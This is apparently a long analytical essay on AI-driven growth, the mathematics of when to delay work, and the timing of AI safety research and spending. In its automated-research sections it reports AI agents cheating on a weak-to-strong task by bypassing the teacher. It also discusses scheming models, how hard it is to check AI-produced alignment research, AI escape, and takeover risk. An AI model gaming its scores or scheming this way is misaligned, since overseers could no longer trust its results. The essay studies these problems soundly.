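The best-known people in AI may not represent their colleagues' views. In a survey published in March 2026, academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, successful forecasters and members of the public predicted US economic growth around 2030. The median answer was about 2.5% a year, compared with an official and private baseline of about 2%.

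The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists give this scenario a 14% chance. Even if it happened, the experts would expect growth of only about 4%. Doubts about AI's abilities therefore explain only part of the gap between economists and AI insiders. Most of the rest is probably disagreement about the tasks that would remain and how long companies would take to reorganise. The formula for bottlenecks implies that these remaining tasks could greatly limit output, even if AI surpassed people at many others.

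The forecasts also cover different periods. A forecast of 4% growth in 2030 is compatible with one of 30% in 2045, and a model in which the last tasks to be automated matter most would predict something like that sequence.

### Growth in 2026

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and the US economy to grow 2.3% (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The fund blames the slowdown on higher oil prices, whose damage the AI boom has partly offset.

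US gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of gross world product, grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) report *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4%, and growth in the second quarter was 2.2%. A single quarter means little because growth can vary widely between quarters. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that it was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

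Part of the current growth comes from building AI rather than using it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter, by the first estimate. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton judges that the net contribution was more modest, because much of this equipment was imported and GDP counts only domestic production. A building boom can also raise GDP for years without making anyone more productive.

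Productivity is a better test. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers output per hour in businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

American productivity growth has returned to its long-run average after a weak decade. The latest quarterly rate, 4.9%, is the highest since 2020, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put it at 3.6% a month earlier. A more promising sign is that output per hour at companies outside finance rose 5.0% over the year, though manufacturing productivity fell 0.1%. If the 5.0% pace lasts for several years and spreads to other businesses, it will be hard to explain without AI.

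In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that explosive growth was coming and found none, which Davidson took as a reason to doubt that it would arrive within about twenty years. One sign would be a fall in workers' share of income, which drops towards zero in Trammell and Korinek's models as machines take over the work. In American businesses outside farming, that share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the decline started long before AI could do much work, so it is only weak evidence of explosive growth under Nordhaus's test.

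### Why AI can double in months while output grows slowly

METR's time horizon grew about tenfold in a year when the world economy grew about 3%. The time horizon measures the length of tasks AI models can do, not the economic value of doing them. A model that can do four-hour tasks instead of two-hour ones is not worth twice as much to the economy, and it may be worth no more to a company that still needs a person to check the result.

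Output responds to what people do with AI, and AI is still a small part of what they buy. A product's contribution to growth is roughly

share of total output × growth in the amount sold

The revenue of the leading AI companies gives an idea of AI's share of the world economy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion in October. With $65 billion for Anthropic, the total is $115 billion, or about 0.1% of gross world product. If these sales triple within a year at constant prices, they will add at most about 0.2 percentage points to world growth.

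Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's contribution. It misses what users gain beyond the price they pay, and free services hardly appear in GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, so that gap was small in the past. Revenue can also overstate AI's contribution, because some of it merely replaces spending on other software or on staff.

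Adoption takes time as well. Philippon finds a break in American productivity around 1930, almost half a century after the first power stations opened. It took that long because companies had to rebuild factories around electric motors. They can start using software much faster than they can rebuild factories, but they still have to change who does what and who is responsible for mistakes.

If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would reach 0.9% of today's world product after two more years and almost 8% after four. In the fourth year alone, it would rise by about 5% of today's world product. So by 2030, either this revenue will have stopped tripling, world growth will have risen visibly, or customers will be paying for AI with money that now goes to other suppliers and to wages.

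## When does growth make it worth waiting?

If computers and AI models keep improving, people who start a job next year will work faster than people who start it today. Those who wait may even finish first, but only if the job is long compared with the tools' doubling time and those who start early can't switch to better tools along the way. Waiting can also be worthwhile if starting uses up something that would otherwise grow, such as invested money.

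### The 26-month rule

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when a researcher should delay starting a long calculation. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound. It assumes that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, so the researcher can buy a computer now or wait and buy a faster one.

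Let L be the time the job takes on today's computer, T the doubling time and w the wait. Then

total time = w + L·2^(−w/T)

An extra month of waiting costs a month, but it also shortens the job by a fraction of about ln 2/T, or 3.9% when T is 18 months. The total is smallest when the gain and the cost are equal, which is where the derivative is zero:

1 − L·(ln 2/T)·2^(−w/T) = 0

L·2^(−w/T) = T/ln 2

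The left side of the last line is the time the job takes on the computer bought after the wait. The researcher should therefore wait until the job would take T/ln 2, which is 26 months here, and then start. If the job already takes less than that, waiting only delays it. Solving for w gives

best wait = (T/ln 2) × ln(L·ln 2/T)

The table shows the results in months for a doubling time of 18 months.

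| Job on today's computer | Best wait | Finished after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | none | 24 | none |
| 41 | 12 | 38 | 3 |
| 60 | 22 | 48 | 12 |
| 120 | 40 | 66 | 54 |
| 240 | 58 | 84 | 156 |

Each time the job doubles in length, the best wait grows by only 18 months. If the tool improved only as fast as the world economy grows, about 3% a year, a job would have to take more than 34 years to be worth postponing.

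### When to launch a starship

In a 1944 science fiction story, travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left later in faster ships. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) calls this problem the incentive trap. Travellers have no reason to leave as long as they expect later ships to overtake them.

According to the waiting formula, the incentive to keep waiting eventually ends. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, quotes Kennedy's example of a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres per second, the trip would take 12,000 years. If the speed doubles every 100 years, travellers who wait 690 years can make the trip in 100 years and arrive 790 years from now.

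The best time to leave is slightly earlier. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result that waiting about 635 years and then travelling for 145 gives the earliest arrival, after 780 years in total. Leaving 55 years late delays arrival by only ten years, so the exact departure date matters little as long as the assumed growth rate is right.

The quotation gives that rate as 1.4% a year, which would double the speed every 50 years instead of every 100. The figures would be consistent if 1.4% were the growth rate of energy, because a ship needs four times the energy to go twice as fast.

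The growth rate is much harder to know. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared an 1804 steam locomotive with the Voyager 1 space probe and found that top speeds had doubled every 15 years. At that pace, Kennedy's travellers should leave after 137 years and would arrive after 158. They should leave at once for any destination they could already reach within 21.6 years. Heller warns that small changes in the assumed growth rate dramatically change such predictions.

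### Tools that improve during the job

Travellers on a starship can't fit an engine invented after they left, but many people can change tools halfway through a job. If they adopt every improvement as it appears, their speed after t months is 2^(t/T) times the starting speed. Adding up the work done until it equals L gives

total time = T × log₂(1 + L·ln 2/T)

Suppose a job takes 24 months with today's tools, and the tools double in speed every six months. Someone who waits until the best time to start, then never upgrades, finishes about 17.5 months from now, while someone who starts immediately and keeps upgrading finishes in about 11.5 months. The table gives the results in months for other doubling times.

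| Doubling time | Best wait if tools are fixed at the start | Finished after waiting | Finished by starting at once and upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | none | 24.0 | 17.0 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

Upgrading is the best option in every row because someone who has started work gets each new tool on the same day as someone who is waiting, but has already done some of the work by then.

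The second column shows that faster growth at first makes waiting worthwhile and lengthens the best wait, up to a maximum of about 37% of L. Beyond that point, faster growth shortens the wait because good enough tools arrive sooner. The starship is far past that point, so faster growth means an earlier launch and somewhat slower growth means a later one.

Early work with weak tools still contributes little. In the six-month row, someone who starts six months late but then keeps upgrading finishes after 13.5 months, only two months later than if they had started right away, and works for 7.5 months instead of 11.5. An employer who pays by the month might prefer the late start, because the wages spent on early work would buy more progress later.

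A puzzle from 1999 shows both effects. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explains that he designed it for a time capsule at MIT so that nobody could solve it faster by running many computers at once. Solving it took about 80 trillion calculations, one after another, and a computer of the time could do 3,000 a second. Someone who never upgraded their computer would have needed more than 800 years.

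Rivest meant the puzzle to take 35 years. According to MIT News, he assumed the solver would buy the fastest new computer every year. Under his assumptions about computer speeds, a solver who could buy only one computer would have done best to wait 34 years before starting, and would have finished after 48 years in total. With yearly upgrades, the first 13 years of work would have completed less than 7% of the calculation, so a late starter would have lost little.

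Two late starters solved it in 2019, well ahead of Rivest's schedule. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, finished on 15 April after three years and three months of computation. A team using specialised chips finished on 10 May after only two months, according to Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. The team finished 25 days after Fabrot, although it had started about three years later.

Starting also teaches people things they can't learn by waiting. In One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, describes a game he helped build that led teams through inventing something. GPT-4 then made much of that work unnecessary, and he writes that he could have waited, but that he could not have built the AI version without first learning how to make such games. One of his readers points out that a project already under way can adopt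 each new model and keep its data and tests, whereas a starship can't change engines mid-flight.

The formulas also assume that somebody else keeps improving the tools, which is safe for one buyer to assume but not for a whole industry. A reader of Centauri Dreams notes that if everyone waited for next year's computers, there would be no sales to pay for developing them.

### Training runs, a mixed case

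Companies that train AI models face a version of this choice with a fixed deadline. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) ask when a company should start training to get the most computation by the deadline. A later start gives it better chips but less time to use them. If computation per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the best run lasts 1/g, the same threshold as T/ln 2.

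If only chips improve, the estimated best length for a training run is 3.6 years. It falls to 1.2 years if algorithms also improve, and to 6.5 months if budgets also grow. But if the company can add new chips during the run, the best length rises to 10.2 months, because starting early no longer locks in the old hardware, though it still locks in the algorithm. A later estimate by Epoch AI, which leaves out growing budgets, puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months.

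Companies have not timed their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* examined 95 runs and found that they used chips that were two and a half years old on average. Companies can reuse their chips after a run, so they don't have to recover the whole cost from one model. New chips also come out only every year or two, so waiting a few months often brings no improvement. The longest run in the data lasted six months, so the formula may still be right about the upper limit on a run's length.

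### Money that grows until someone spends it

Money earns no further returns once it is spent, so spending it is more like launching the starship than running the project that keeps adopting new tools. Invested at 5% a year after inflation, a sum doubles in about 14 years. Whether the owner should wait depends on how the cost of the goal changes in the meantime.

Foresters have long faced a similar decision about when to cut a tree. *The Growth Period Decision* discusses the economist Irving Fisher's recommendation to maximise present value, which is the timber's value after allowing for the interest that money could earn elsewhere. In the simplest version, the owner should cut the tree when its percentage growth falls to the interest rate. If the tree grows along a logistic curve that starts at 10% a year and the interest rate is 4%, the owner should cut it at 60% of its full size.

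*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* assumes that a given sum helps people less as they get richer. In its model, the benefit of a small gift is proportional to the gift divided by the recipients' consumption. If investments return r a year and consumption grows at g, the benefit of giving later therefore grows at about r − g. With returns of 5% and consumption growth of 3%, each year of waiting adds about 2% to the benefit. Donors who expected these rates to last would always do better by waiting another year, so they would never give.

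In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion to poor people now and they earned 7% a year on it, they would have about $8.7 trillion after a century, as much as a foundation would have at the same return. If they would rather spend the money now, a donor who waits needs a reason to overrule them. This is a strong objection to delaying cash gifts, but a weaker one to saving for research that nobody can do yet.

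The best time for a donor to give also depends on other donors. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. Patient donors can save because impatient ones are already paying for the early work.

### Deadlines, hazards and uncertain growth

A deadline can make waiting a mistake even when waiting would probably finish the job sooner. Suppose the results of the 60-month calculation in the first table are useless after 60 months. Starting at once just meets the deadline. Waiting 22 months should finish the job after 48 months in total, but if computers double in speed every 36 months instead of every 18, the total is 61 months and the job misses the deadline. The researcher would notice the slowdown while waiting, but by then it might be too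 late to meet the deadline even by starting immediately.

A donor who saves money to spend later may lose the opportunity to use it. The yearly chance of this, called the hazard, reduces the gain from waiting. If waiting adds 2% a year, a 2% hazard cancels the gain. If the hazard starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, it reaches 2% after 15 years, so the donor should wait until then to spend. If the hazard is already 3%, the donor should spend now. This applies to money for AI safety research if the research becomes useless once a dangerous system is in use.

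If a job is worth something only when it is finished, the same hazard doesn't change the best starting date, because the plan that finishes earliest is also the most likely to finish in time. But people have a further reason to start early if the job produces useful results along the way.

Uncertainty can favour either waiting or starting now. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied irreversible investments whose costs and benefits change unpredictably. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the costs, because waiting leaves the investor free to drop a project that turns bad. The same reasoning favours starting now when a delay cannot be undone, for example because a launch window would close or a skilled team would break up.

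Prices can also rise for a while. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, up from $2.69 in August, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Newer chips were scarce, so companies rented older ones instead. A company that had put off a job in August to get cheaper computing would have paid 22% more for the same chip in September.

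## Should safety work be done now or later?

Safety work can wait if much cheaper labour could do it later and there would still be time to use the results. AI agents already do some well-specified safety research for a few dollars an hour. Waiting helps much less with work that needs human judgement, new institutions or long experiments.

### Ord's reasons for and against delay

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord examines whether to work now or later on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He gives one main reason for delay, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have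 solved the problem anyway.

Ord counters this with four reasons for early work. A change of course does more good the sooner it comes. Skills, efficient organisation and political influence stay useful once people have them. Money and movements can grow, so an hour spent recruiting early might bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research has what he calls serial depth, where each stage has to wait for the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper.

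In 2014 there seemed to be plenty of time before AI reached roughly human level. Half the experts in a survey expected this to happen after 2040, and the median estimate among leading AI researchers was 2050. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

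Whether to do safety work now or later depends largely on when dangerous AI arrives. If a movement grows 20% a year, an hour spent recruiting for it becomes about a hundred hours of work after 25 years, but only 1.4 after two. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and on that forecast Ord's reasoning favours direct work over recruiting. Nearsightedness about which work will be useful is also a smaller problem, because researchers can experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones.

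Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. A two-year delay matters a great deal now, though it hardly mattered when the danger was thirty years away.

One reader who commented on Ord's essay in January 2026 thought that more of the past decade's effort should have gone into building the community and less into research, because there are still too few talented and influential people for the biggest problems. That may be right, but research and recruitment are hard to separate because, as Ord noted, early research can make a field credible enough to attract others.

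### How fast should donors spend?

Donors can save their money, so the waiting argument applies to them most directly. A simple model treats everyone who funds AI safety as a single donor with a fixed sum. Artificial general intelligence arrives at an unknown date. If the donor has paid for enough research by then, the remaining money can go to other good causes, and if not, everyone dies. Nobody knows beforehand how much research is enough. The donor decides once a decade how much to spend and invests the rest. The best plan depends on the median arrival date:

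| Median arrival | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 100 years away | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |
| about 30 years away | up to 3% a year |
| 10 years away | 5% a year for a decade, then 1% to 2% if AI has not arrived |

In the model, an earlier arrival of AI justifies faster spending, but the rate never exceeds 5% a year, so even a donor who expects AI in ten years keeps at least half the money through that decade. The rate stays this low because the model assigns value to money left over after AI arrives. In an earlier version, which counted only survival, the donor spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes everything. A donor who doubts that charitable money will be much use in a world with superhuman AI should therefore spend faster than 5% a year.

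The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. In practice, someone has to find and train the researchers, which is another reason to spend earlier. Because the model works in ten-year steps, it is little help to a donor who expects the decisive period in 2027 or 2028.

The same model can describe labour, with recruiting in place of investing. Suppose today's researchers can supply 1% of the work needed, recruiting expands the field by 20% a year, and the median arrival date for AI is 30 years away. The best strategy in the model is then to do nothing but recruit until that date, even though there is a 50% chance that AI arrives sooner. This makes sense only because a field that small would probably fail anyway if AI came early.

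### Handing the research to AI

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls the use of AI to boost safety research the main alignment strategy of AI companies. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

The case for this strategy comes from the arithmetic of growth. If research labour multiplies by a factor g every year, the share of all the work that gets done more than n years before the end is

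g^(−n)

The table gives this share for two years before the end.

| Growth in research labour | Share done more than two years before the end |
|---|---|
| 25% a year | 64% |
| Doubling every year | 25% |
| Tenfold every year | 1% |

If AI labour grows tenfold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon, nearly all the work happens at the end. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports a common form of this view, that "most of the relevant AI-safety work will be done at crunch time". Its author suspects that people who say this lack ideas for what to do now, but admits that the reasoning has some logic.

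Early safety work can have a large effect even if it makes up a small share of total hours. If the first 1% of hours makes all later work 5% more productive, for example by pointing it in a better direction, it is worth five times its share. The prospect of much more labour later is also no reason for today's researchers to stop, which *“Endgame safety” for AGI* compares to hibernation. Researchers who start now and keep going achieve more than those who wait, as in other jobs where the tools improve along the way.

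Carlsmith defends the strategy in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could do that research too. If people could solve the whole problem by themselves, they could also reach this easier goal and then finish much faster with AI's help. They might be able to reach it even if they couldn't solve the whole problem alone.

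The argument is sound and is a good reason to aim for the easier goal, but it doesn't include a way to judge whether an AI system's research is good enough to rely on.

### What AI safety researchers have achieved

The best evidence comes from two experiments in 2026. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. Results are scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

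Two human researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier work and scored 0.23. The AI agents scored 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000 for 800 hours. If the two people worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic pays human researchers, their time cost nearly as much, about $17,000.

The agents' best method worked less well on other tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on programming. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, but the half-point gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect the way they adapted the method caused this weak result, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

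Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Limiting how often agents could submit results stopped such tricks only at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Teams of five AI agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. For all ten, the agents found training methods that reduced the problem, including on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

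For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the plan relies on AI agents making many attempts cheaply. At $4 an hour each, five agents can work for 48 hours for $960, not counting the chips that train the models, while one person costs $1,200 for eight hours.

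In a test closer to the real plan, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

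Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automating safety research as a way for it to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The experiments support this for problems where results can be scored, but for other problems someone first has to decide what to measure.

### Who checks the results?

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that automating safety research will work, even if the AI agents never try to sabotage it. They point out that the research has to end in a judgement of how likely the next model is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. Nobody can safely test this by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to infer the answer from honesty tests, weaker models and signals inside the network, and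 they have no known correct answers to check that inference against.

Human approval is a poor substitute for known correct answers. Training an AI system to satisfy human reviewers removes only the errors they notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no person would make them. For example, an agent can reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

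Errors can also arise when researchers combine many correct results. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies each halve the odds that it is. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption and would have looked reassuring whether or not the model was scheming, the probability is about 9%, and more studies of the same kind would hardly lower it. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

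In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in this case an undiscovered mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is hard to check, and models are still weak at tasks that need judgement. But he thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He proposes automating this experimental work first, then using huge amounts of it to improve the methods for checking everything else.

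Much of the disagreement is about whether methods that work on models people can check will also work on models they can't. Neither of the 2026 experiments tests this, because both gave the agents a score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that could provide better evidence, using finished research projects that are too recent for the AI to have learned about. Researchers would already know the right conclusion, so they could measure how often a checking method finds it.

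A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thinks that capabilities research may be easier to automate than safety research, because its results eventually show up in objective figures such as revenue, and a company can usually recover from a failure and try again. If so, waiting gives safety researchers better tools but helps capabilities researchers even more. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* also raises the concern that if automation starts smoothly, people would become complacent about handing safety research over to AI.

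### Labour that arrives with the danger

Carlsmith expects that any AI system able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research. Much of the AI labour for this research may therefore become available only shortly before the danger, or at the same time.

How much can be done in such a short period depends on whether the work can be done in parallel. Suppose AI supplies a hundred times today's research labour for six months, equivalent to fifty years of work at today's pace. If the problem needs one breakthrough and each team has a 5% chance of finding it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent teams will succeed. But if the solution takes ten successive steps of three months each, and each depends on the one before, it will take two and a half years however many agents are available.

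Slow experiments are one cause of such delays. In the study by Chen and colleagues, training took about half an hour per method, so five agents could train 150 methods in 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked continuously for two days, the same search would take two months. The researchers worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

Institutions are slow as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives, are feasible only if people begin before AI progress becomes extremely fast. Governments have to trust one another enough to sign a treaty, even though an AI system can draft one in minutes.

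Someone who expects a clear warning might save resources until it comes and then spend them all at once. This works for problems that extra labour can solve quickly, but a treaty or a long series of experiments needs an earlier warning. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has already doubled is arguably a warning that such a person should act on.

### What if the AI help never comes?

*Which questions can't we punt?* applies the waiting argument to strategy, the study of how society should handle advanced AI. It recommends leaving most questions about the later stages, such as how to govern space or the welfare of AI systems, until research capacity is a hundred times greater. The paper's guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. In the meantime, it recommends studying the decisions that will come up before then.

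One reader replied with a useful calculation. If p is the probability that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question in time, work on it today keeps this fraction of its value:

(1 − p) + p/100

The fraction is about a half at p = 50% and about a ninth at 90%. One project can easily be several times as valuable as another, so a discount of a half shouldn't rule out an unusually important late-stage question. The reader doubts that p often exceeds 90%, because outsiders may lack access to the best AI, AI may learn engineering long before philosophy, or people may need the answer earlier than expected.

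According to the paper, a probability above 90% can be reasonable for questions that will become very easy, but people should still do a quick first analysis of the questions they postpone. That is sensible, because even a rough answer would be valuable if the AI help did not arrive.

### Which arrival date should people plan for?

Many people concentrate on early arrival dates because few others have prepared for them and the risk of an AI takeover seems higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asks how much good a given effort would do in each case, which it calls leverage. For work against a takeover,

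leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

If advanced AI arrives later, people will have more time to gather resources and understand the problem. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from now until the end of 2035, its resources would grow 2.4-fold to 7.5-fold. But governments and other donors would also have longer to act, so the community would have less to add.

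The value of the future without a takeover also depends on the date. Two researchers estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having decision-makers with good enough values, and reflecting well on those values. Multiplying these chances gave one researcher 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other 0.044 and 0.068. The first researcher's results are four to five times the second's, but both rate 2035 higher, by about 30% and 50%, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power.

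Forethought concludes that experienced people who can do direct work immediately should probably focus on scenarios where AI arrives early, since they can reduce the risk enough to make up for this difference. Donors should focus on arrival dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work on improving a future without a takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives even later.

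These estimates are fragile, and the two researchers admit that repeating the exercise on another day could have reversed the ranking of dates. The estimates also leave out how likely each date is, so a donor has to add that. If a donor gives 2027 a 45% chance and 2035 a 20% chance, planning for 2035 is better only if the money would reduce takeover risk by at least 1.5 to 1.7 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case. A large foundation could quite possibly achieve this, but a small donor who could pay an existing team next month is less likely to.

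### Sorting the work

How soon AI can take over a task depends mostly on how well people can specify and check it. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted in March that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work within six to twelve months. He expected much smaller gains, perhaps a doubling of productivity, in turning a vague worry into a precise question, and thought AI would take over strategic judgement last. The first prediction looks a little early. In November, OpenAI's agents still failed at about half of its two- to four-hour research tasks when working alone.

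Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sees no need for safety researchers to speed up the automation of experiments, because AI companies are already building the same abilities for their own research. He would rather they improve the measures those experiments will target and make AI better at conceptual work, for example by collecting training data.

The table lists work on known failures under "start now" if the models are already in use, because a better method next year won't help this year's users.

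| Kind of work | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which dangers to measure and designing the tests | Start now | AI agents need a good target before their labour is useful |
| Finding reliable ways to check AI research | Start now | People need them before they hand over important judgements |
| Long experiments and research in dependent steps | Start now | Extra labour shortens them only a little |
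| Laws, international agreements and checks on power | Start now | Governments and trust between them change slowly |
| Fixing known failures in models already in use | Start now | People are exposed to those failures today |
| A cheap first analysis of late-stage questions | Start now | It is insurance in case AI help comes too late |
| Recruiting students and other slow ways to build the field | Start now if AI may arrive after 2030 | The benefit takes years to appear |
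| Running standard tests and carrying out well-specified methods | Can wait | AI agents already do much of this cheaply and are improving |
| Improving scores on existing safety tests for future models | Can wait | Agents can search hundreds of methods once the model exists |
| Detailed plans for space or for law after superintelligence | Can wait | Later researchers should have more help and a clearer view |
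| Spending money reserved for AI research labour | Can partly wait | The labour should get cheaper, but the money is useless if it comes too late |

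## Should AI development slow down so that safety work can catch up?

A delay is worthwhile if the risk from AI falls faster than the harm from waiting grows. For people alive today, the main harm is that many would die before advanced AI could help them. Counting future generations as well can justify a much longer delay. In both cases, the best length of delay depends mostly on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

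### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation for severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die each day.

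Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's main model also allows waiting while safety work lowers the risk. Let P be the current probability that a launch kills everyone, and k the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, 1/1,400. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

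kP + m₁ = m₀(1 − P)

On the left is what another year of waiting gains. The launch becomes safer by kP, and m₁ stands for the extra year of ordinary life, which is 1/1,400 of a long one. On the right is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, so k is about 0.105. The formula then gives a launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which takes 8.1 months. The table shows how the answer changes with the speed of safety work.

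| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety work makes waiting pointless, and very fast work makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest waits are in between.

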